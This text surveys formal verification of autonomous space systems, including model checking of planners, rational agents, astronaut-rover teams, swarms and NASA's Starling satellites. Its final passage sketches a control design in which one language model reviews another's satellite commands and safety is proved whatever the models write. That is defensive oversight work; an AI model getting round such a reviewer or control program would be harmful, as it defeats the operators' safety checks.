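The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the thin layer of unverified code that connected each verified program to its surroundings. Faria (2017) quotes the study in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, and reports that the researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none.

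Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain how such bugs arise. A verified program still depends on an unverified operating system, for example to send its messages, and its proof may rest on a wrong assumption about that system. The specification may also be too weak. If it does not require a repeated request to take effect only once, a program that carries out the request twice can still pass verification.

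Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, and contrast this with the many known protocol bugs in unverified systems. Jones (2017), replying to Faria under the same title, argues that verified systems should instead be compared with systems on which engineers spent the same resources in other ways. He is right that the study cannot show that proof was the best use of the money, but it does show where to look for bugs after a proof. On a spacecraft, testers should concentrate on device drivers, timers, the scheduler and the format of commands, because the proof only assumes how these behave.

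### Checking the methods against one another

Proofs, simulations and physical trials have different weaknesses, so engineers can use each to look for mistakes in the others. Farrell and colleagues describe this corroborative approach for BERT 2, a robot at Bristol Robotics Lab that helps a person assemble a table. The robot has to hand over a table leg, but only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all correct.

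Suppose a model checker proves that the robot never lets go too early, but the simulated robot drops a leg. Either the simulator has a mistake, or the model leaves something out, such as a delay between reading the pressure sensor and opening the hand. The engineers find out which, correct it, and run the model checker and the simulation again. If the simulated robot always behaves well but the real one drops a leg, both the model and the simulator may be wrong about the sensor. Physical trials are slow and few, so engineers can save them for testing the assumptions behind the proofs and simulations.

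The space-debris project, whose physical trials exposed requirements that did not fit the hardware, combined methods in a similar way. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for the robotic arm in FRET, verified some of the software with the proof tool Dafny, and generated runtime monitors. They then deliberately introduced faults in simulation and on a physical test rig, and the monitors detected them.

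Disagreement between methods is more informative than agreement. If the engineers misunderstood when the person is ready to take the table leg, they may build the same mistake into the model, the simulator and the pass mark for the trials. All three methods will then give the same wrong answer, just as separately written programs can fail on the same input. Even a simulator as detailed as the digital twin of NASA's Perseverance rover reflects its builders' beliefs about the machine. It helps if different people build the model and the simulator, each working from the hardware documents rather than from the other's work.

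A single task can also combine methods. After the K9 experiment, Brat and colleagues used a model checker to generate every plan up to a certain size, along with the temporal formulas each plan should satisfy. The rover software then ran the plans while a monitor checked the formulas. This addressed two weaknesses of the experiment, the testers' unsystematic choice of plans and the runtime team's reluctance to write formulas by hand. The monitor still checks each formula only against the order of steps that occurs in a given run, so it can miss a violation that needs a different order.

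### When AI writes the proofs

Much of the cost of verification is skilled labour. In JPL's work with ACL2, the main difficulties were finding versions of the theorems that were general enough and proving that directories never form a loop. AI can do this kind of work without making the result less trustworthy, because a proof checker rejects a faulty step whoever wrote it. A-IC3 already relies on this safeguard when it uses machine learning to search for invariants.

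Models and requirements have no such safeguard. Even the best language model in Newcomb and Ochoa's 2026 study mistranslated some requirements. If a resulting formula is too weak, an AI prover may well prove it, leaving the engineers with a valid proof of the wrong statement. Somebody still has to compare the formula with what the mission needs.

AI therefore speeds up proving more than it speeds up deciding what to prove. Suppose verifying a component takes 70 days of finding invariants and writing proofs, and 30 days of agreeing the requirements and comparing the model with the machine. If AI does the first part in a tenth of the time, the total falls from 100 days to 37. Even an instant prover would save only seven more. Larger savings would have to come from the other 30 days of work, where mistakes are hardest to detect.

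A proof about a design also does not automatically carry over to the code. Raft, an algorithm that keeps several servers in agreement, has a formal specification, yet programs based on it still contain bugs. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026) argues that such code is only as sound as the assumptions of the people or language models that wrote it. Antithesis sells testing software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found support it.

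If AI can prove properties of the code itself and repair the proofs when the code changes, proofs could keep up with a changing design as random tests do, which would remove one of the obstacles JPL faced. Engineers could then use proofs for more of the software and spend more of their testing time on the hardware and the code that connects it to the verified parts.

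## Checking the decisions of planners and agents

Spin could search a simplified version of Remote Agent's Executive because the Executive was a conventional program with several tasks. The Planner and the diagnosis program, Livingstone, instead each combined a general reasoning engine with a model of the particular spacecraft. Engineers can reuse such an engine on the next mission but have to write a new model.

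### Checking the model instead of the engine

Pecheur recommends that mission engineers trust the engine as a C programmer trusts a compiler. The engine relies on a few well-documented algorithms and rarely changes, so its developers can verify it once, preferably with a theorem prover. Model checking the engine and the spacecraft model together is impractical because every state would have to include the engine's large data structures. The spacecraft model alone is much easier to check. It is already abstract, so a tool can often translate it for a model checker without simplifying it first.

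A Livingstone model lists the normal and faulty modes of each component, the commands that change them, and their effects on the sensors. It reduces sensor readings to values such as low, medium and high. Researchers at NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that translates these models into the language of SMV. Engineers state requirements in Livingstone's own notation, and the translator turns them into CTL. "Whenever heater h1 is on, temperature t1 is high" becomes:

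```
AG ((h1.mode = on) -> (t1.temp = high))
```

The translator can also generate requirements of its own. Suppose a valve closes when it receives a command and jams when the pressure is high. If the command arrives while the pressure is high, a carelessly written model puts the valve in both modes at once. The translator therefore generates a formula for each mode requiring that no two of its transitions can apply together.

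Developers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on their model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. SMV could check properties such as whether the plant could recover from failures. The model had about 10⁵⁰ states, but SMV processed it in under a minute. Every state was within three steps of the start, so SMV, which searches whole sets of states at once, needed very few rounds.

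Researchers also translated a small robot model from the language of Remote Agent's Planner for model checking and found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took 0.05 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for Spin.

An engine can still give a poor answer from a correct model. A planner that takes shortcuts in its search may miss a plan that exists, and Livingstone cannot distinguish two faults that produce the same readings. Pecheur suggests running the real engine in a simulator while a test program systematically tries different faults and task orders. This would test the engine and the model together, though only in a few typical scenarios.

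### Earth Observing-1

NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite compared new pictures of the Earth's surface with older ones. When it detected a change such as a flood or a fire, its software set a goal of taking a more detailed picture, and a planner called Aspen worked out how. Aspen looks for one good plan quickly and does not explore all the possibilities. Engineers tested a planning model by giving Aspen various goals and reading the plans it produced, perhaps a hundred of them.

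Spin can search far more of the plans that a model permits. Smith, Holzmann and colleagues presented a method for this in *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (2005), and Havelund, Groce and colleagues automated the translation from Aspen's language to Promela in *Automated Testing of Planning Models*. Each activity becomes a task with two indivisible steps, its start and its end, and a plan is a run of the Promela model. To obtain a plan, the engineer has Spin check the claim that no run reaches the goal, and Spin returns a plan as the counterexample.

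Their small example is a rover that drills a hole, sends the results and charges its battery. The battery starts with 75 units and must never fall below 10. Drilling uses 70 units, sending uses 30, and one charge adds 25.

1. The researchers asked for a run in which the rover sends results. Spin returned one in which it does so before drilling, because the sending activity did not check that there was anything to send.
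2. After they added that check, Spin found no plan at all. Drilling and sending use 100 units, which is all that the initial 75 and the charge of 25 supply, so the battery would end at 0 instead of 10.
3. They raised the initial charge and the battery's capacity by 10 units each. Spin then found a sensible plan, and a further search found no plan that sent results without drilling first.

The Earth Observing-1 model had more than 100 activities. The tool translated the model's 7,300 lines into about 4,000 lines of Promela. The designers worried that one activity might write to the satellite's data recorder while another was using it. Spin searched 10 million states in 11.6 minutes on one processor and found no such clash. A longer search covered 2.5 billion states in 2.6 days, or eight hours on eight processors, and also found none.

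This is strong evidence but not a proof, because Spin used its memory-saving mode and did not explore every state. The translation also left out the durations of activities. That omission might cause a false alarm, but it could not by itself cause Spin to miss a clash.

### Dangerous plans that no planner would choose

A planning model describes what each action requires and changes, but not why anyone would take it. The model therefore permits many runs that achieve nothing, some of them dangerous. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) illustrates this with a diver who must photograph an underwater cave and return to the surface. Each swim between two locations uses one tank of oxygen, as does taking the photograph. The safety requirement is that the diver never runs out of oxygen away from the entrance.

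| Runs that the checker considers | Violation found |
|---|---|
| All runs | The diver takes one tank, swims into the cave and cannot return |
| Runs in which the diver takes the photograph | The diver takes two tanks and is stranded after taking the photograph |
| Runs in which the diver takes the photograph and returns to the surface | The diver completes the mission, then goes back in and runs out of oxygen |
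| The same runs, stopping as soon as the diver completes the mission | None |

No sensible planner would return any of these three dangerous runs for the full goal. The first two do not achieve it, and the third continues after achieving it. Shrinah and Eder exclude them in two steps. They check this formula instead of `G safe`:

```
(F goal) → (G safe)
```

They also add a condition to every transition in the model so that no transition can occur once the goal holds. A counterexample must then be a run that reaches the goal and breaks the safety requirement on the way. If there is none, every plan from that starting state to that goal is safe.

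False alarms matter because an engineer may respond by forbidding actions that the mission needs. Shrinah and Eder find a false alarm in the 2005 work by Smith and colleagues. A planner had to schedule five activities that each produced a block of data, but the memory held only four blocks. Spin reported a schedule that ran both memory-clearing activities at the start, when there was nothing to clear, which left no room for the fifth block. A planner that must schedule all five activities would reject this schedule, so the criticism is fair on that assumption. But the schedule is a real possibility if the planner may drop an activity when it runs out of room.

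With goal constraints, each result covers only one goal. The engineer has to repeat the check for every goal, and Earth Observing-1 set itself new goals whenever its pictures changed. The method also assumes that the planner never adds unnecessary actions to a plan. If a plan fails halfway, for example because the diver loses a tank inside the cave, the planner has to start again from a state that the original check did not start from. Engineers who expect plans to fail should therefore repeat the check from the states where failure might happen.

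### How a rational agent decides

A planner produces a whole schedule in advance, whereas a rational agent chooses what to do next from its current beliefs and goals. Its beliefs are the information, possibly wrong, that it holds about itself and its surroundings, and its goals are what it is trying to bring about. Its programmers supply plans, which are short recipes for particular situations. When the agent selects a plan for a goal, the goal becomes an intention. Carrying out the plan changes the agent's beliefs or the world, and the agent then chooses again.

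*Agent Based Approaches to Engineering Autonomous Space Software* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2010) describes such an agent, programmed to keep a simulated satellite in its orbit. A separate program, the abstraction engine, turns incoming position data into a belief about whether the satellite is inside or outside its permitted zone. When the agent believes the satellite is outside, it adopts the goal of returning. It then calls the control software to calculate a path and follow it.

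They wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a language for rational agents. Here is a short program in simplified Gwendolen for a rover that searches an area for a lost sample tube. It is based on a search-and-rescue robot in Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*.

```
1  +!leave : {B at(S), B tube}
             <- +found, +leave;
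2  +!leave : {B at(S), not B tube, B unchecked(T)}
             <- +empty(S), -at(S), move_to(T), +at(T);
3  +!leave : {B at(S), not B tube, not B unchecked(T)}
             <- +empty(S), +area_empty, +leave;
```

Each plan begins with the event that triggers it, here the goal `leave`. The braces contain what the agent must believe before it can use the plan, with `B` for "believes". The steps follow the arrow. A plus sign adds a belief, a minus sign removes one, and `move_to(T)` is an action for the motors. A separate rule, not shown, makes `unchecked(T)` true for any other square T that the rover does not yet believe to be empty. The agent keeps trying these plans until it believes `leave`, meaning that it may leave the area.

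If the rover sees the tube, it uses plan 1. Otherwise, it uses plan 2 to go to another square, or plan 3 if no squares are left to check.

### The checker AJPF

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), an extended version of Java PathFinder, executes the agent program itself. An interpreter written in Java runs the program, and AJPF explores the alternatives at every choice.

The agent's surroundings still need a model, but it can be very simple. When the rover looks for the tube, the model picks "tube" or "no tube" at random, and AJPF explores both. The model doesn't represent the camera, dust or landscape. Engineers list the possible perceptions by reading the abstraction engine's code. If the agent receives messages from other agents, AJPF can vary those in the same way.

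Requirements are formulas in LTL with additional operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. `B tube` is true if `tube` follows from the agent's current beliefs, whether or not there is a tube in front of the rover. One requirement for the rover is that it leaves only if it believes it has found the tube or believes the area is empty:

```
G (B leave → (B found or B area_empty))
```

Suppose there are two squares, the rover starts in square 1, and it looks once in each square. AJPF has three runs to examine.

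| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look in square 1 | tube | no tube | no tube |
| Look in square 2 | not needed | tube | no tube |
| Plans used | 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Beliefs just before adding `leave` | found | empty(1), found | empty(1), empty(2), area_empty |

The formula holds in every state before the rover adds the belief `leave`, because the condition on the left of the arrow is false. When the rover adds `leave`, it already believes `found` in runs A and B and `area_empty` in run C, so the formula holds in all three runs. The order of steps in the plans matters, because if plan 1 added `leave` before `found`, the formula would be briefly false.

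This requirement would not catch every mistake. Suppose a slip in the rule for `unchecked` left out square 2. The rover would see no tube in square 1, conclude that the area was empty and leave, and the formula would still hold. A second requirement exposes the error:

```
(G not B tube) → (F B at(1) and F B at(2))
```

This means that if the rover never believes it sees the tube, it eventually believes it has been in each square. The faulty rover never goes to square 2, so AJPF would report a counterexample.

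### Satellites and unmanned aircraft

In their 2018 paper, Dennis and colleagues applied AJPF to agents that steer satellites into formation. They had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures, and on model satellites in a laboratory. They ran these checks on a laptop:

| Requirement, with the assumptions stated in the formula | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
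| One satellite reaches its position, with no thruster failures | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite reaches its position although one thruster may need repair | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken, when any of three may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The leader comes to believe that four satellites have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader moves the satellites from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

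The analysis revealed situations that the tests had missed. For example, a thruster could report a new failure after the agent had already abandoned the manoeuvre, or fail again after a successful repair. The researchers added plans for these cases.

AJPF explores far fewer states than other model checkers. In the third check it covered about 3.5 states a second, whereas Spin covered about 14,000 a second on one processor for Earth Observing-1. Each AJPF state takes far more work to produce because the checker runs an interpreter inside a modified Java virtual machine. Dennis and colleagues say the method is slow. They could not include repairs to all three thrusters in the second check because the formula became too large to process in a reasonable time.

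To limit the search, they also assumed that perceptions change only when the agent acts. The check would therefore not find an error caused by a perception changing at a bad moment in the agent's reasoning, like the signal that Remote Agent missed.

In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues used AJPF to check a 36-plan agent, which flies a simulated aircraft, against three of the British Rules of the Air. One rule requires an aircraft to turn right if another approaches head-on. A second requires left turns near an airfield unless the pilot has other instructions. The agent should put avoiding a collision first. When the researchers deliberately removed this priority, the aircraft began to turn right and then turned left, and AJPF found the error. Checks took minutes or hours, compared with milliseconds for simpler models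 of the aircraft in Spin.

The researchers then made the agent behave more like a good pilot. If the approaching aircraft is already banking to its left, turning right could cause a collision, so the agent turns left too. This breaks the literal rule, and the checker would have reported the sensible turn as an error under the original formula. The researchers therefore replaced that formula with separate ones for an approaching aircraft that is turning left, turning right or giving no sign of its intention.

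*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) later extended this to 23 properties based on the Rules of the Air and interviews with experts. Using AJPF, the researchers found that one version of the agent violated one of these properties, so they corrected the agent and repeated the check.

Some of the formulas require much less than the rules they represent. Three rules, to turn right, to take all possible measures against a collision, and not to fly dangerously close to other aircraft, all became the same formula:

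```
G (B intruder → F B phase(emergency_avoid))
```

The property requires the agent to enter its emergency phase eventually, but it sets no deadline and does not specify which way to turn. The turn depends on the route planner and the flight controls. The researchers assume that both work correctly and that the sensors are always accurate.

### Choosing rightly on the available information

Dennis and colleagues propose verifying that an agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe, rather than verifying outcomes. They argue that nobody can model the physical world completely, so any proof about outcomes depends on assumptions. In a detailed model of the world, these assumptions may be in code that the people relying on the proof will not see. An agent has a limited number of choices, so a checker can examine all of them. Engineers can add assumptions about the world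 afterwards, as explicit formulas.

Webster and colleagues add that aviation regulators already have procedures for approving airframes and conventional control systems. They argue that the new part of an autonomous aircraft is the software that replaces the pilot, and a pilot has to make the right decision with the information available.

The proposal replaces `G not bad` with `G B not bad`, which means that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. Dennis and colleagues also describe this as the agent never believing that something bad is happening, but that is the weaker formula `G not B bad`. A rover with no information about the slope never believes it is about to tip over, so it satisfies the weaker formula, but it fails the stronger one because it has no reason to believe it is safe. Engineers should use the stronger formula for any hazard the agent is supposed to watch for.

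Suppose that in run C the lost tube is in square 2 under a layer of dust. The camera software reports no tube, so the rover concludes that the area is empty and leaves. Both of the rover's formulas hold, and the agent has chosen correctly given what it believes, but the mission has lost its sample. If the software had mistaken loose sand for rock, a decision that was correct in the same sense could have led to the loss of the rover.

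To prove that the rover really finds the tube, engineers need three assumptions:

- The rover believes it sees the tube exactly when it is in the tube's square.
- The rover believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The tube does not move.

The proof combines these assumptions with the second formula that AJPF checked. Suppose the rover never believed it saw the tube. By that formula, it would at some point believe it was in the tube's square. It would then really be there, so it would believe it saw the tube, which contradicts the supposition. Dennis and colleagues used an automatic prover to confirm the same argument for a robot looking for a trapped person on a grid of nine squares. The first assumption is false for the dusty tube, so the proof does not apply there.

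With this separation, engineers know where to look for the fault and can reuse the agent's proof with a better camera. But it leaves the hardest part, checking the source of the agent's beliefs, to other methods. In the rover design that Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues describe in *Verification for space robotics*, a vision system supplies information to a planner, and an agent chooses the shortest of the planner's routes. They suggest formal methods, simulation and testing for the agent but only testing for the vision system, so the evidence is weakest for the component that supplies the beliefs.

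Small errors in perception can also add up. In a separate model, Webster and colleagues gave the unmanned aircraft a sensor that detected 95 per cent of approaching aircraft. The unmanned aircraft responded correctly from start to finish in only 87 per cent of runs, presumably because a run could include several encounters.

When a rule concerns the outcome itself, the researchers do model the physical world. In the 2014 study, they added aircraft positions to the model to verify that the agent keeps at least 500 feet from an intruder. For a cruise-control agent, Dennis and colleagues relied on an existing proof that cars do not collide if they accelerate only at a safe distance, and used AJPF to show that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, these results rule out a collision if that belief is correct.

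An agent can also be at fault for its own ignorance, and a belief formula can cover some of this. One of the aircraft's 23 properties requires the agent to keep asking the radio system for instructions from air traffic control, however long the flight lasts. The rover's engineers could similarly require a second look from another angle before it believes that a square is empty:

```
G (B empty(2) → B second_look(2))
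```

The program above fails this check, because plan 3 marks square 2 as empty after a single look.

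## Checking teams of robots, people and satellites

AJPF can check one member of a team by letting messages from the others arrive in any combination. Checking the whole team requires a model of every member and of the links between them. State explosion is then worse than for a single spacecraft, because messages in transit add to the number of states. Five messages that may arrive in any order, or not at all, allow 326 outcomes.

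Tasks on one spacecraft can read the same lock table, but a satellite in a team has only its own sensors and the messages it receives, which may be late. Many requirements for teams therefore concern what one member knows about another.

### Knowledge and strategy

In a logic of knowledge, `K(A, p)` means that agent A knows p. A knows p if p is true in every reachable state that looks the same to A as the current one. Anything an agent knows is therefore true, although its beliefs can be false.

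Suppose satellite A must not fire its thruster until satellite B has closed its telescope cover, because the exhaust would dirty the mirror. A sends a request over a radio link that can lose messages, and repeats it until B acknowledges. B closes the cover when the first request arrives, keeps it closed, and acknowledges every request it receives.

| State | A has received | B has received | Cover | Does A know the cover is closed? | Possible next states |
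|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | nothing | open | no | 1, 2 |
| 2 | nothing | request | closed | no | 2, 3 |
| 3 | acknowledgement | request | closed | yes | 3 |

In state 2 the cover is closed, but A does not know this because state 2 looks the same to it as state 1, where the cover is open. If A fires only after an acknowledgement, the design satisfies `AG (fire → K(A, closed))`. Checking the simpler formula `AG (fire → closed)` would give the same result, because A decides using only its own information. If A could fire in state 2, it could also fire in state 1.

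Other requirements need the knowledge operator. `AG (closed → AF K(A, closed))` requires A to find out eventually that the cover has closed. It fails because the link can lose every acknowledgement, which keeps the satellites in state 2 forever. B cannot tell state 2 from state 3, so even in state 3 it does not know that A knows. A could send a third message to tell B, but A would then not know whether that message had arrived. However many messages the satellites exchange, the sender of the last one does not know whether it arrived. If the link can lose any message, no protocol that ever lets the satellites fire can guarantee that they fire together or not at all, so engineers need a design in which a temporary disagreement does no harm.

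The best-known checker for such formulas is MCMAS, which Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues developed at Imperial College London. The engineer lists each agent's private states, the actions it can take in each, and how all the agents' actions change those states. MCMAS finds the reachable states with BDDs, then groups those that look the same to an agent. If the model leaves out some reachable states, the answer can be wrong. For example, if the engineer forgets that the link can lose messages, A appears to know that the cover is closed as soon as enough time has passed for its request to arrive. Luckcuck and colleagues list a project that used MCMAS on autonomous underwater vehicles, with a model translated from structured English.

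MCMAS can also check properties about strategies. The formula `<A> F closed` means that A can act so that the cover eventually closes, whatever the other agents do. If the link counts as an agent, this is false in state 1, because the link can lose every request. However, `<A, link> F closed` is true, so the engineers need an assumption about the link.

A useful strategy must also be one the agent can follow. A cannot tell state 1 from state 2, so it has to act the same way in both, although with a view of the whole system it could wait in state 1 and fire in state 2. Enforcing this makes the search for a strategy much harder, and if several agents may also use everything they remember, no algorithm can settle every case.

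### An astronaut and a rover

Verifying a team that includes a person requires a model of what that person might do. *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations* (Webster, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) models a working day at an outpost on the Moon or Mars. The astronaut chooses among construction, geological surveys, filmed activities and other work. The rover carries tools, films activities or collects samples, and surveys alone when the astronaut does not need it. While the astronaut is indoors, the rover checks the habitat for structural damage. Several of these roles come from field trials that NASA held in the Mojave Desert in 1999.

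The researchers wrote the model in Brahms, a language developed at NASA Ames for describing how people and machines work together. Each Brahms agent has beliefs and "workframes", rules for what to do when certain beliefs hold. One workframe makes the astronaut consider construction and adopt it as a goal with 25 per cent probability. The work then takes an hour. When the rover learns of the goal, it adopts the goal of helping, and it drops that goal if the astronaut switches to something else.

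NASA has used Brahms agents in real operations too. The agents coordinated rovers, spacesuits and habitats in a simulated Mars environment. Cardoso and colleagues mention Brahms systems for monitoring astronauts' health and for mission control of the International Space Station. One mission-control system, OCAMS, took over from flight controllers who had routinely copied files by hand between the station and a duplicate file system on the ground.

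To check the outpost model, Webster and colleagues translated it automatically into Promela and ran Spin. Spin ignores the 25 per cent and tries both outcomes of every choice. All four requirements held:

| Requirement | States | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the astronaut chooses work that does not need the rover, it eventually surveys alone | 1,348,495 | 9.4 GB | 38 s |
| If the astronaut starts construction, the rover eventually helps | 1,160,503 | 8.1 GB | 32 s |
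| If the astronaut decides to leave the habitat, the rover eventually sends video | 1,498,157 | 10.4 GB | 70 s |
| If the astronaut is in the habitat, the rover eventually monitors it | 1,105,121 | 7.8 GB | 30 s |

Automatic translation avoids copying errors but often produces larger models than an engineer would write. Here, each state took about seven kilobytes. The first version, with a 12-hour day, was too large to check in a reasonable time, so the researchers cut the day to five hours. They argue that the other seven only repeated the same choices. That is plausible, but the short day is an under-approximation, so the check could miss an error that needs a longer sequence of activities.

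The formulas also require less than the mission does. A rover could satisfy the third requirement by starting to film after the astronaut was already outside, even though leaving the habitat is dangerous because the airlock loses its pressure. The model also assumes that the rover always detects what the astronaut has decided and that the astronaut only does things on the list, so it doesn't cover an astronaut who collapses. The proof is good evidence that the rover's rules for switching between jobs are consistent, but weaker evidence that the astronaut would be safe.

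### Swarms

NASA's Autonomous Nano Technology Swarm (ANTS) was a concept for sending about a thousand small spacecraft to the asteroid belt. Most would be workers with one instrument each. Rulers would assign the work, and messengers would relay data. The designers expected to lose many craft, so the important requirements applied to the whole swarm, such as being able to finish a survey after losing any one ruler.

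NASA researchers tried four formal notations on parts of the design. Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) suited the exchange of messages, WSCCS added priorities and probabilities, X-machines added memory, and Unity Logic supported reasoning about how states change. They found that none of the four was sufficient alone and proposed combining them. They wrote partial specifications but did not prove that a thousand craft would behave as intended. Luckcuck and colleagues list another project, on a system for assembling ANTS robots. Its engineers specified the behaviour in a notation called Z and monitored the running program against the specification, but did not prove the program correct.

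Direct model checking works only for very small swarms. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes earlier work that used probabilistic models close to the robots' actual control programs and could feasibly check only fewer than four robots. In *Distributed Autonomous Systems*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues offer test problems in which two to ten agents hold a formation, and analyse safety for a case with two agents.

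### Proofs for any number of agents

Parameterised verification means checking whether a property holds no matter how many identical agents a team has. One way to do this is to find a cut-off, a team size such that if the property holds for a team of that size, it holds for all larger teams. A model checker can then check the cut-off size and each smaller size.

Suppose satellites in a ring pass round a token, and each may transmit only while it holds the token. No two may transmit at once. In 1995 Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved that the cut-off is four for a property of any two members of such a ring. In a ring of 50, the other 48 satellites affect any given two only by delaying the token. One satellite in each of the two gaps between the pair can cause the same delays as 20, so four satellites are enough. The proof requires that the token carries no data and that the formula does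 not count steps, which rules out the operator X.

Many designs have no such shortcut. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every design, whether a property holds for all team sizes. A row of simple machines can act as a computer, with each machine storing one piece of the computer's memory. If an error occurs only when the computation finishes, deciding whether some team size fails means deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop, which is impossible in general. Token rings have the same problem if the token can carry data. Even where a cut-off exists, it may be too large to help. If a relay satellite has room for 100 messages and all its neighbours send one at the same time, the design first fails with 101 neighbours.

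Cardoso and colleagues describe another method, a logic that refers to rovers in general instead of numbering them. In this logic, "if the astronaut starts construction, some rover eventually helps" is a single formula, and a proof of it covers any number of rovers.

One example is a vote among rovers on whether a particular rover should go to an astronaut. Every rover broadcasts its preset vote, 0 to reject or 1 to accept, and then keeps the lowest value it has received. A single 0 is therefore enough to reject the proposal, and the formula to prove is that eventually all the rovers hold 0 or all hold 1. The model assumes that every message arrives. If only one rover votes 0 and another rover misses its broadcast, the rover that missed it accepts the proposal while the rest reject it.

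To keep proofs manageable, the logic allows each statement about the future to mention only one unspecified rover. It therefore cannot express that whenever one rover asks another for help, the second eventually answers the first. The provers are also harder to use than most model checkers. In 2026, Farrell and colleagues still counted multi-robot systems among the difficulties of verification, especially teams of different robots that can reconfigure themselves.

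### Proofs about satellite teams

Engineers cannot realistically test a satellite formation on the ground, as Tarasyuk, Pereverzeva and Troubitsyna point out in *An Experiment in Modeling Satellite Flight Formation in Event-B*. Their work drew on Proba-3, a European mission that launched in December 2024. One of its two spacecraft blocks the Sun so that the other can photograph the faint corona. The spacecraft fly as little as 25 metres apart, so a coordination error could cause a collision.

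*The Formal Derivation of Mode Logic for Autonomous Satellite Flight Formation* presents a design for a pair of satellites, a leader and a follower, in Event-B, a descendant of the B method that Matra used for the Paris Métro. The leader sends the follower the name of the next operating mode, and the follower switches and acknowledges before the leader switches. The proof shows that the two are never more than one mode change apart. If the link fails, each satellite enters the safest mode without needing information from the other.

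For this to work, both spacecraft must detect the failure. The design therefore requires regular messages and treats silence as a fault. The model simplifies this by having the link notify both satellites whenever it loses a message. A real radio link sends no such notification, and one satellite may keep receiving messages while the other receives none. The proof about modes does not cover the time limits and distances that determine whether both would react soon enough to avoid a collision.

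In *Formal Verification of a Generic Algorithm for TDM Communication*, Popovic, Popovic and colleagues (2025) checked an algorithm that satellites use to exchange data in successive time slots, for example to work out their orbits. A fast satellite may send data for the next slot before a slow one has finished the current slot. The slow satellite stores the early message and checks its stored messages first when it needs that data. They modelled the algorithm's Python program by hand in CSP, and a model checker proved that the satellites never deadlock and always finish.

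Their result covers only networks in which every satellite talks to every other. They chose this case because it involves the most messages, but the intended networks are usually chains or rings, which they acknowledge still need checking. The model also assumes that no message is lost. In the algorithm as modelled, a receiver waits until the message it needs arrives, so one lost message could leave it waiting forever. *Towards Formal Verification of Federated Learning Orchestration Protocols on Satellites* (2024) presents a related model of satellites that train a shared machine-learning system, but it is limited to two spacecraft on one orbit and a trivial learning algorithm.

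### Starling

NASA has flown a system that goes beyond what these proofs cover. Its four Starling satellites, each about the size of two cereal boxes, launched in July 2023 with software called Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy. The satellites measure electrons in the upper atmosphere by receiving GPS signals, and they decide among themselves which GPS satellites each should observe. No satellite is in charge, so they share their data by radio and each works out a plan for the whole group. If all have the same data, they should arrive at the same plan.

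The evidence that this works comes from testing, not proof. In *Design and Testing of Autonomous Distributed Space Systems*, Cramer, Cellucci and colleagues ran four copies of the software, one for each satellite, on a simulated network, using measurements from an earlier European mission. The copies agreed on a plan in 71 to 96.4 per cent of time steps, depending on how the software weighed new signals against strong ones.

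Agreement was rarer in orbit than in the simulation. In *Advancing Autonomy in Distributed Space Systems*, Adams, Frank and colleagues report on three satellites, because the fourth had drifted out of radio range. During one period in March 2024, the three had the same plan in 893 of 2,709 time steps, or 33 per cent, often for only a few seconds at a time. The figures are not directly comparable with the simulation's, because conditions differed, but the real network and the changing view of the GPS satellites evidently affected agreement.

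One of the disagreements illustrates the problem of knowledge. At 01:19:07 on 22 March, two neighbouring satellites each had a plan that left GPS satellite 8 to the other. If each followed its own plan, no satellite observed it. One plan from the same second also included a GPS satellite that was out of view, an error the software corrected in the next step.

The disagreement did little harm, because the designers had decided from the start that the satellites did not always need to agree. A missed signal means losing some data. The same rate of disagreement would be unacceptable if the plans were for manoeuvres at close range. Both faults also suggest good requirements for a model checker to test, namely that no satellite ever assigns a target that is out of view, and that the plans soon agree once the shared data stop changing.

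The team did use exact reasoning for one job, checking the command schedules that people write for the satellites. Each satellite's schedule could contain more than 300 commands, and a rehearsal showed that moving everything by 15 minutes took a great deal of work. Adams and colleagues therefore built Splinter, a tool that checks the timing constraints across all the satellites and reports any that cannot be met together. It does not check the decisions that the satellites make.

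NASA has since given the software more authority. In 2025, the satellites began switching on their own radios when one detected a sudden rise in electron density, and then planned observations together, according to NASA (2025). In another test, Starling took responsibility for avoiding a simulated collision with one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and NASA says it planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself. Making one side responsible is a sensible precaution, because two satellites that both move to avoid each other can still collide.

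Over two years, the team ran nearly 100 ground tests of a simulated swarm of up to 60 spacecraft providing navigation around the Moon. Without a cut-off, success with 60 spacecraft does not establish that a larger swarm would work.

### Teams of language models

Large language models can also work in teams. Nobody can list all the states of a language model or predict everything it might write, but engineers can still check the rules under which the team operates. Suppose one language model proposes commands for a satellite, a second reviews them, and an ordinary program carries their messages and transmits the approved commands. In the formal model, each language model may produce any message the program accepts, at any time. A safety property proved for this over-approximation holds whatever the language models write, provided the formal model describes the program correctly.

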